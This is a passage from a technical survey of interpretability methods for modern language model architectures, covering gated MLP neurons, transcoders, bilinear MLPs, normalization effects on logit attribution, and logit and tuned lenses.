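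The scores are exact, but keeping the matrix fixed makes the vectors depend on absolute position, so a singular direction no longer corresponds to one direction in the residual stream. If the same two residual vectors both moved ten places later in the text, their score would stay the same, but the method could divide it differently among the singular directions. Franco and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of the signals, then tested whether a judge could use the descriptions to tell strong examples from random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The percentage falls as the share of dimensions each model rotates rises (none, a quarter and all), as one would expect if rotation blurs the signals. But the models also differ in size and training data, and nobody has yet separated these explanations,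 for instance by comparing signals from fast-rotating and slow-rotating pairs of dimensions within Gemma.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The paper adds rules that assign part of the score to the rotation matrices that encode position, through the queries and keys. The method keeps only positive contributions when it combines layers, so its map could miss rotations that mainly suppress attention, as Jonasson's offset features do.

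## Gated MLPs and the meaning of a neuron

RoPE changes only the attention half of a block. Most developers who adopted it also replaced GPT-2's MLP with a gated one, which changed what a neuron is.

A GPT-2 neuron has one input vector, $w_{\text{in}}$ (a row of $W_1$), and one output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$ (a column of $W_2$). Leaving out biases, its activation on a normalized input $x$ is

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

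and it adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. A gated neuron has a second input vector, $w_{\text{gate}}$, and multiplies two signals:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This design is called SwiGLU, and GeGLU differs only in applying GELU to the gate instead of Swish. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced both. The extra input vectors need a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the model the same size. Log-perplexity still improved, from 1.679 with GELU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain.

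"The neuron fires" is a fairly complete statement about a GPT-2 neuron, but for a gated neuron it leaves out the direction of the effect. If the input signal of a GPT-2 neuron is 2, its activation is about 1.95, and like any strong activation in GPT-2 it pushes along $+w_{\text{out}}$. If the gate signal of a SwiGLU neuron is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76, which is then multiplied by a second signal. When the second signal is +1, the activation is +1.76 and the neuron adds its output vector. When it is −1, the activation is −1.76 and the neuron subtracts the same vector. When it is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, although its gate is open.

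The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Two models could therefore compute the same function while a neuron's activations are positive in one and negative in the other. A tool that keeps only positive activations discards half of the neuron's behavior, and which half it discards depends on an arbitrary result of training.

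### What survives of the key-value memory

Much neuron analysis rests on an interpretation by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat each neuron's input vector as a key $k_i$, which matches patterns in the text, and its output vector as a value $v_i$, which promotes certain next tokens:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

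ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To test the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron's examples all stopped in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the model's output embeddings to rank the tokens. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token matched the actual next token of the neuron's top example for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

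The output of a gated MLP can still be split exactly into a sum of one term per neuron. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes out this sum, in which each neuron still has one fixed value vector and its coefficient is now the product of the two signals. But no single key determines the coefficient any more, and it can be negative. A neuron with a negative coefficient suppresses the tokens at the top of its value vector's ranking and promotes those at the bottom, so the usual list of top tokens shows the opposite of its effect.

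### Examples, counts and descriptions

Lists of top-activating examples can mislead in two ways. If the software ranks texts by the gate alone, it mixes texts on which the neuron pushes in opposite directions, and a reader may conclude that the neuron responds to unrelated concepts. If it ranks them by the signed product, the list is coherent but may cover only one of two behaviors. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B whose negative activations promote the word "when" in contexts that call for an expression of time. Its positive activations suppress "when", and the standard list of highest activations would show only this suppression.

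*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a paper on introspection in language models, still defines a neuron's activation as the gate after Swish, without the second signal. A model that reported this number perfectly would be reporting how far the gate was open, but not whether the neuron was adding or subtracting its output vector.

Counting active neurons requires a threshold, and Geva and colleagues used zero, which is natural with ReLU. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied the same threshold to gated MLPs, counting a neuron as active when the product is positive. In one variant, they kept only the ten largest activations. The formula ranks signed values, so a neuron at +0.5 ranks above one at −8. Neurons still did almost as well as SAE features in the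 middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On sparse probing, where a classifier has to detect a concept from a few features, the full set of neurons scored 0.827 on Gemma and 0.876 on Llama, against 0.846 and 0.879 for SAEs. Keeping only the top ten lowered the neurons' scores to 0.768 and 0.832. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop came from removing negative activations and how much from removing the other activations outside the top ten. High scores are also easy to get on this metric, since a randomly initialized Llama scored 0.837.

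Matrix names also vary between papers. Ye and colleagues use "gating matrix" for the linear signal, which most other work doesn't treat as the gate. Someone who copies code between projects by matrix name can get the wrong vector without an error message.

A threshold on the gate can also mislead, because the second signal can cancel an open gate or amplify a nearly closed one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) measures this in two very small models. In the 9-million-parameter model, the gate signal exceeded 0.88 only 2.7% of the time, but those cases carried 49% of the summed squares of the activations. The figures for the 30-million-parameter model were 5.0% and 55%. By this measure, a count of neurons above that threshold would miss about half of the layer's activity. The paper also tests a gate function that falls back to zero for large inputs. Validation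 loss changed by only about 0.1%, but the share of the summed squares from cases above 0.88 dropped to 12% and 9%. So a threshold calibrated on one gated model can be wrong for another that performs equally well. It is unknown whether models a thousand times larger would give similar numbers.

Automated neuron descriptions inherit these errors because a language model usually writes them from the top examples. One fix is to write two descriptions per neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this from the weights, without running the model on text. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a weight vector and finds several nearby directions that each affect a few vocabulary tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. To describe a neuron, they take 25 directions from $w_{\text{gate}}$,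 which controls whether the neuron fires, and 25 from $w_{\text{in}}$, which determines the sign. They sort the $w_{\text{in}}$ directions by sign and combine each group with all the gate directions to produce the two descriptions.

They tested the descriptions on 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a language model judging which of two descriptions better explained an example. Their descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong set built from top examples when tested on moderately strong activations (ranked 100th to 500th). On the strongest activations, they roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top examples with vocabulary lists. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from separating the signs, since ROTATE also replaces examples with weights, but separating them beat the three other ways of combining directions they tried.

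Circuit tracing shows more directly what a positive-only rule would lose. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Thirteen of the 23 had negative activations. One of these was neuron 8079 in layer 23, and rescaling its activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of a set of 50 similar questions.

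Their method also has to divide credit between the two signals. The usual method multiplies each input by the output's gradient with respect to that input. For a product $gu$, this gives $g \cdot u$ for the first signal and $u \cdot g$ for the second, so the total is twice the true value. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each multiplication, which makes the neuron's total correct. The split between the two signals is still a convention, because they always get equal credit, even if the gate was open on every text and only the second signal carried information.

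### Six ways to relate input to output

In a GPT-2 neuron, the cosine between the input and output vectors indicates roughly what the neuron does to the direction it detects. The neuron adds more of that direction when the cosine is near 1 and removes it when the cosine is near −1. A gated neuron has three such cosines, one for each pair of its gate, input and output vectors. Gerstner and Schütze use two of them to define six classes, treating a cosine as nonzero when its absolute value exceeds 0.5. They ignore the sign of the cosine that involves the gate vector, because flipping the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together would reverse it without changing the neuron.

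| Class | Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Cosine of $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ (absolute) | Typical effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | Removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | Strengthens whatever $w_{\text{in}}$ picks up, if a separate condition holds |
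| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | Weakens whatever $w_{\text{in}}$ picks up, if a separate condition holds |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Adds or removes the gate direction, in proportion to the second signal |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Adds or removes a direction unlike either input |

They applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, 25% of neurons fall into one of the first five classes, and as many as 50% do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of those neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

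Someone who treated $w_{\text{gate}}$ as the input vector would miss most of this. Conditional enrichment neurons, the largest of the five groups, have a gate cosine near zero, so their output would seem unrelated to their input. Findings from GPT-2 can't be assumed to hold in gated models either. Earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers, whereas in the gated models they appear mostly in the last few. This doesn't show that gating caused the difference, because the models also differ in many other ways.

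The two input vectors of a gated neuron are usually close to orthogonal, but they can still respond to different aspects of one concept. Gerstner and Schütze found this in several of the neurons they examined by hand and call it double checking. Two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a cosine of about 0.7 with $(1,1)$. A neuron that requires both signals to be positive responds to a narrower range of inputs than one that requires only one of them.

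The classes describe weights, and a neuron's behavior on real text can differ from its class. For example, a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B mostly suppresses the word "again". On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate signal is slightly negative. Swish then outputs a small negative number (its minimum is about −0.28), which flips the sign of the product of the two signals, and the neuron promotes "again". In GPT-2 such a small negative value doesn't matter much, but here the second signal multiplies it. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies for being easy to interpret, and they had not yet run ablations to test what each class does for the model.

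### Two features per neuron, and the match with transcoders

Researchers turned to transcoders because single neurons respond to many concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines what transcoders add once researchers treat gated neurons properly. It reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron's strong activations fall into two regimes, which are about equally common. The gate signal is positive in both, but the second signal is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other.

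A little algebra shows why this gives two features. Write $g$ for the gate signal and $u$ for the second signal. When $g$ is large, Swish barely changes it, so

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

If the two signals are similar in size, a positive activation therefore depends mostly on the direction $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a negative one mostly on $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. So Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features with opposite outputs.

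They then looked for these features in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the models, neuron features accounted for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations, although they were a minority of every dictionary. They were much rarer in early layers. A researcher who compared transcoder features with $w_{\text{gate}}$ alone would miss most of these matches and conclude that the features were new. If a neuron's two input vectors are orthogonal and equally long, even a perfect copy of one of its features has a cosine of only 0.71 with the gate vector, and a copy with a true cosine of 0.9 drops to about 0.64.

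The remaining features look less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, each with 32,000 features, that differed only in their random initialization. About 9,800 features from one run reappeared in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored about 0.05.

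Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately, and their features are easier to interpret at moderate activations, where single neurons respond to several things. They are also much better at picking out specific phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while the best neuron was for almost none of them. When used in place of the MLP, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but only with an extra linear map trained on the output of the selected neurons. All 13 transcoders were for dense models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The analysis also covers only strong activations, so it would largely miss cases like the "again" neuron.

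### Bilinear MLPs

A developer who wanted an MLP that researchers could analyze from its weights could drop the gate's nonlinearity altogether. The activation is then exactly the product of two linear signals, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show what this allows. For any output direction of interest, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token, the layer's contribution is $x^{\top} Q x$, where the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the result, so it has an ordinary eigendecomposition:

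$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector $e_i$ is an input direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the strength and sign of its effect. No terms mix different eigenvectors, so a researcher can rank them by eigenvalue magnitude and drop the ones with small eigenvalues. For a single neuron with orthogonal input vectors of equal length, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of those vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski found approximately these directions in trained gated models.

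Pearce and colleagues tried this on a puzzle about finding the rule behind an image classifier, which answered "true" for images resembling one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its weights gave one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector was the target image. One eigenvector covers both cases because squaring gives the same result for an image and its negative. They also found a circuit in a small language model that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but they needed SAE features to describe its inputs and outputs.

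Using a bilinear MLP seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear version reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, between SwiGLU's 1.636 and GELU's 1.679. Pearce and colleagues found no difference from SwiGLU for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal data. The bigger obstacle is that developers have to choose the design before training. Treating an existing SwiGLU model as bilinear assumes that Swish returns its input unchanged. This is nearly true for a gate signal of 4, where Swish returns 3.93, but for 0.88 it returns only 0.62. In the small models that Ge and colleagues measured, about half of the squared activation came from gate signals below 0.88.

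## Normalization and the attribution of outputs to components

Attention heads and neurons, gated or not, each add a vector to the residual stream, and direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the model's output logits into the contributions of those vectors. Normalization complicates this because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on every term in it. Newer models have changed GPT-2's normalization formula, applied normalization at different points in the network, and added it to queries and keys.

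### Folding, centering and freezing

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon},$$

and RMSNorm computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

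The learned parts are easy to deal with. If the next layer multiplies the normalized vector $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot z + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,z + (W\beta + b),$$

so a researcher can absorb $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next layer's weights and forget about them. This is weight folding, and it is exact for both kinds of normalization. Someone who skips it and multiplies the stored matrices gets QK and OV tables that leave out $\gamma$.

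Subtracting the mean is also a linear step, and interpretability software can do it in advance by centering every vector that a component might write to the residual stream. In GPT-2 this changes nothing, because every layer that reads from the stream first applies LayerNorm, which removes the mean anyway. RMSNorm does not remove it. For example, the vector $(3, 1)$ has a mean of 2 and a centered form of $(1, -1)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LayerNorm turns both into $(1, -1)$, while RMSNorm leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged but turns $(3, 1)$ into about $(1.34, 0.45)$. Apart from $\epsilon$, $s^2 = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$, so centering an RMSNorm model changes the scale as well as the direction. The altered model still produces text, and how far it departs from the original depends on how large the means were.

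Heimersheim (2024) misses this difference in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. He gives an RMSNorm formula that divides by the centered $\sigma$, and concludes that LayerNorm and RMSNorm are equivalent after folding. With the usual formula, which Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *QK-Normed MLA*, the two are equivalent only for vectors whose mean is already zero. The slip doesn't affect Heimersheim's experiments, which all use GPT-2.

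No fixed matrix can absorb the remaining step, division by $\sigma$ or $s$. Researchers usually freeze the scale in one of two ways. DLA holds it at the value it had at that token in that run, which leaves the model's output on the run unchanged. A more drastic method replaces it with one average for all tokens. When Heimersheim did this to every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at once, the model's performance could not be recovered. The method worked when he applied it one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between. After about 500 million tokens and two GPU-hours, the model had no LayerNorm left, and its loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control fine-tuned the same way.

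### How accurate DLA was on GPT-2

A GPT-2 without LayerNorm makes it possible to check how much of DLA's error comes from freezing the scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They then compared DLA with the direct effect, which is the change in a logit when one subtracts a component's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and normalizes again. If $v$ is the output token's unembedding vector with $\gamma$ folded in and the mean removed, the two quantities are, for a LayerNorm model,

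$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{v \cdot (r - c)}{\sigma(r - c)}.$$

They calculated both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The gap was 58% in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact and zero in the model without LayerNorm, as expected from the algebra.

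Subtracting one formula from the other shows why the error is so large:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) - \mathrm{DE}(c) = v \cdot (r - c)\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(r - c)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\right].$$

The bracket is small, but it multiplies the contribution of everything except the component. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 150 to the logit before scaling, the component contributes 1, and $\sigma$ is 10. DLA assigns the component 0.1. If removing the component lowers $\sigma$ to 9.95, the logit falls from 15.1 to about 15.075. The true effect is therefore about 0.025, and DLA's estimate is four times too high.

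Based on the formula, 49% may also be too pessimistic for many circuit studies. These studies often measure the difference between two logits, such as the right name minus the wrong one, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out of $v \cdot (r - c)$. If the rest of the stream contributed 10 to the difference instead of 150, the error in the example would shrink from 0.075 to 0.005. Baroni and colleagues did not report the error for logit differences.

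DLA misses most of the effect of GPT-2's "confidence neurons" because it holds $\sigma$ fixed. These few neurons in the last MLP each write a large vector that changes all logits about equally, so DLA finds almost no preference for any token. They act mainly through $\sigma$, making the whole distribution more or less confident by changing the length of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues replaced each of the top three confidence neurons with its average activation. This changed the loss in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm, where these neurons had no effect. That version was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

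Heimersheim takes the small drop in performance from removing LayerNorm as evidence that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behavior. The confidence neurons are a limited counterexample, since removing LayerNorm raised the loss on filtered text by only 0.03 to 0.10 across the four model sizes. A model without LayerNorm is also a different model and can fail where the original does not. On unfiltered text, the largest model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

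Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, because lengthening a vector without changing its direction doesn't change its normalized value, so the gradient in that direction is practically zero. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, patching the residual stream before each block, where the method is known to do badly. Removing LayerNorm changed accuracy by an average of −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax or GELU.

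Much of DLA's error therefore predates the newer architectures. A 50% error on Gemma 2, measured in the same way, would not show that Gemma's design caused it, because the error on GPT-2 Small is at least as large. The effect of a change in architecture has to be judged against this earlier error, which few studies on GPT-2 reported.

### When the model normalizes a layer's output

OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 do not normalize a layer's input. They apply RMSNorm to its output, just before adding it to the residual stream:

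$$x' = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(x)).$$

Standard per-head attribution treats each head's output after $W_O$ as that head's contribution to the residual stream. This is correct for GPT-2 and Llama, which add exactly these vectors to the stream. OLMo sums the vectors and rescales the sum before adding it.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced which components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write the "refusal direction", which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The contributions of all heads, MLPs and the token embedding should have added up to the total at the layer under study, but they came to 3.05 times that total. Correcting for the output normalization brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama-3.1-8B, which normalizes only inputs, gave 1.0008 without correction. The error almost went unnoticed because the original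 check only required a ratio of at least 0.90, according to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026).

The correction is short. Let $y_h$ be the contribution of head $h$ before normalization and $y = \sum_h y_h$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \frac{\gamma \odot y}{s(y)} = \sum_h \frac{\gamma}{s(y)} \odot y_h .$$

Once the forward pass has fixed $s(y)$, the rest of the normalization multiplies each entry by a constant, which distributes over a sum. Each head therefore contributes exactly $y_h$ times $\gamma / s(y)$, entry by entry. The same holds for MLPs, and for Gemma 2, which normalizes both the input and the output of each layer.

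Dividing every number by 3.05 would not have corrected the error, because each layer has its own $\gamma$ and its own scale. The error also changed the percentages, which a constant factor would not have done. The MLPs appeared to write 23% of the refusal direction before the correction and 38% after it, so the uncorrected percentages would have misled someone deciding whether refusal depends mainly on attention. The 3.05 comes from one direction in one model, and the error could be larger or smaller for other directions.

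The corrected shares add up exactly, but they do not predict what happens when a researcher removes a head. Suppose two heads contribute $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and $\gamma$ is 1. The sum $(2, 2)$ has a scale of 2, so the layer writes $(1, 1)$, and each head's share is one of the two entries. Setting the first head to zero leaves $(0, 2)$, which has a scale of about 1.41, so the layer writes $(0, 1.41)$. The second head now writes 41% more, although its own computation hasn't changed. In GPT-2, removing a head doesn't change what the other heads in the same layer write, and compensation comes only from later layers. In OLMo, normalization causes some of the compensation within the same layer, so an ablation can make a head look less important than it is, or make its neighbors look as if they had learned to compensate for it.

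Researchers also have to decide whether this rescaling counts as part of a head's direct effect. If it does, DLA in OLMo approximates two scales instead of one, and a reconstruction of 0.9999 does not measure the resulting error. Activation patching avoids the problem of adding up shares because it runs the real model. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the central patching result was identical with and without the correction.

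Output normalization affects weight analysis less. The OV circuit becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_O W_V$ divided by a number that varies with the token. If the researcher folds $\gamma$ into $W_O$, this division doesn't change the order of the output tokens that a copied token promotes through a single head. Comparing the strength of heads in different layers requires the divisors from an actual run.

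### Normalized queries and keys, and capped scores

To keep attention scores from growing out of control during training, OLMo 2 also applies RMSNorm to queries and keys before taking their dot product. Han and colleagues compared 400-million-parameter models trained with this normalization to models trained with a method that shrinks the query and key weights whenever scores get too large. The normalized models had lower loss throughout and averaged 46.3% on benchmarks, against 44.8% for the others.

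Their paper is about saving memory, but its central identity also tells interpretability researchers what they can still get from the weights. Leaving out RoPE, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$\frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q \odot \gamma_k)\, W_K\, x_j}{s(q_i)\, s(k_j)} .$$

The numerator is an ordinary QK circuit with the learned weights folded in. The denominator consists of one number for the query and one for the key, and both depend on the text.

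The query's scaling factor is the same for every token $j$, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing how the tokens rank. The key's scaling factor varies by token and can change the ranking. Suppose the query is $(1, 0)$ and two tokens have keys $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$. The plain dot products are 3 and 2, so a table built from the weights ranks the first token higher. RMSNorm turns the keys into about $(0.85, 1.13)$ and $(1.41, 0)$, so the head gives more attention to the second token. The table ranks the first token higher only because its key is longer, a difference that normalization removes.

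Methods that split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, like the one Kamath and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, remain exact if the researcher divides every term by the two measured scales. But suppressing a feature also changes the scales, so the split no longer predicts an intervention's effect exactly.

Gemma 2 limits scores in a different way, called soft-capping. It replaces a score $z$ with

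$$c \tanh(z / c),$$

which is close to $z$ for small values and never exceeds $c$ in size. Gemma 2 uses $c = 50$ for attention scores and $c = 30$ for the final logits. The function always increases with $z$, so it preserves the order of tokens, both in what a head attends to and in what the model predicts.

Gemma 2's logit cap breaks additivity. Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the logit as it stood before the cap, but a contribution's effect on the capped logit depends on the total. The cap turns logits of 0 and 5 into 0 and 4.95, and logits of 20 and 25 into about 17.5 and 20.5, so a head that raises a logit from 20 to 25 raises the capped logit by only about 3. The cap also invalidates the common simplification of subtracting a constant from all logits, which researchers often do by centering the unembedding matrix. This is harmless immediately before a softmax, but shifting 20 and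 25 down to 0 and 5 before the cap would widen the gap between the capped logits from about 3 to nearly 5 and change the predicted probabilities. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting contributions to the uncapped logit and stating that they have done so.

### The logit lens outside GPT-2

The logit lens depends on the final normalization too, but normalization is not its main weakness. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_m$ is what layer $m$ adds, the model's logits and the lens's are

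$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{m > \ell} F_m\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the scale inside the final RMSNorm as one positive number shared by all tokens, so it affects the logit lens's probabilities but not its ranking of tokens. The lens relies on a larger assumption, that the sum over later layers can be dropped. This works only if those layers add little on average and the middle layers already use the same coordinates as the final layer.

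GPT-2 meets these conditions reasonably well, but many other models do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. The paper also measured bias, meaning how far the lens's average prediction over many texts differs from the model's. Bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final predictions of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia differ from each other by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

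GPT-Neo follows GPT-2's design closely, with learned position vectors, ungated MLPs and LayerNorm on the input. RoPE, gating and RMSNorm therefore can't have caused the failure there, and a researcher who checks only the architecture would not predict it.

Belrose and colleagues' repair, the tuned lens, trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that applying the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ approximates the model's final prediction. The vector approximates the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix accounts for differences in coordinates between layers. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model they tried. It needs new training for each new model, though a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, performing at most 0.3 bits per byte worse.

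According to Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens and the tuned lens are both primarily tools for models that normalize each layer's input. The original transformer instead normalized the whole stream after every addition. People call both that design and OLMo 2's "post-norm", but OLMo 2 normalizes only what each layer adds to the stream, not the stream itself, so the formulas above still apply to it.

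### Lenses on current models

Matching the final prediction is a questionable goal for a lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the question nor the answer. In one example, the intermediate concept was Mars and the answer was "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until the later layers, where it showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens mostly skipped "Mars" and showed "red" much earlier. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

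Their own method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the later layers with a matrix $J_\ell$. This matrix is the average effect, over a thousand text samples and many positions, of a small change in $h_\ell$ on the final residual stream at the same position and later ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concepts best on all six sets of prompts, and the tuned lens did worst. According to Barez and colleagues, even the Jacobian lens is informative only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

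The ranking does not fully hold for open-weight models. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) ran five similar tasks on recent Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. They introduced a lens that passes the chosen vector through the model's actual remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions. Each token then attends only to itself, with a weight of exactly one, so neither attention scores nor query-key normalization affects the result. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the target concept was among a lens's top ten tokens, averaged over all layers and tasks.

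| Model | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 9.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 28.2 |

The Jacobian lens beats the plain logit lens on only two of the five. Part of the disagreement with Gurnee and colleagues may come from the scoring. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at any layer, whereas averaging over all layers penalizes a method that works only in the middle of the model. Averaging also partly explains why every lens scores low, since a concept the model works out halfway through can't appear in the early layers. Still, on these models, the logit lens's failure to show a concept is poor evidence that the model isn't using it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues left out the tuned lens, citing its poor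 results in the earlier comparison, so the table can't show whether it would do better on open models.

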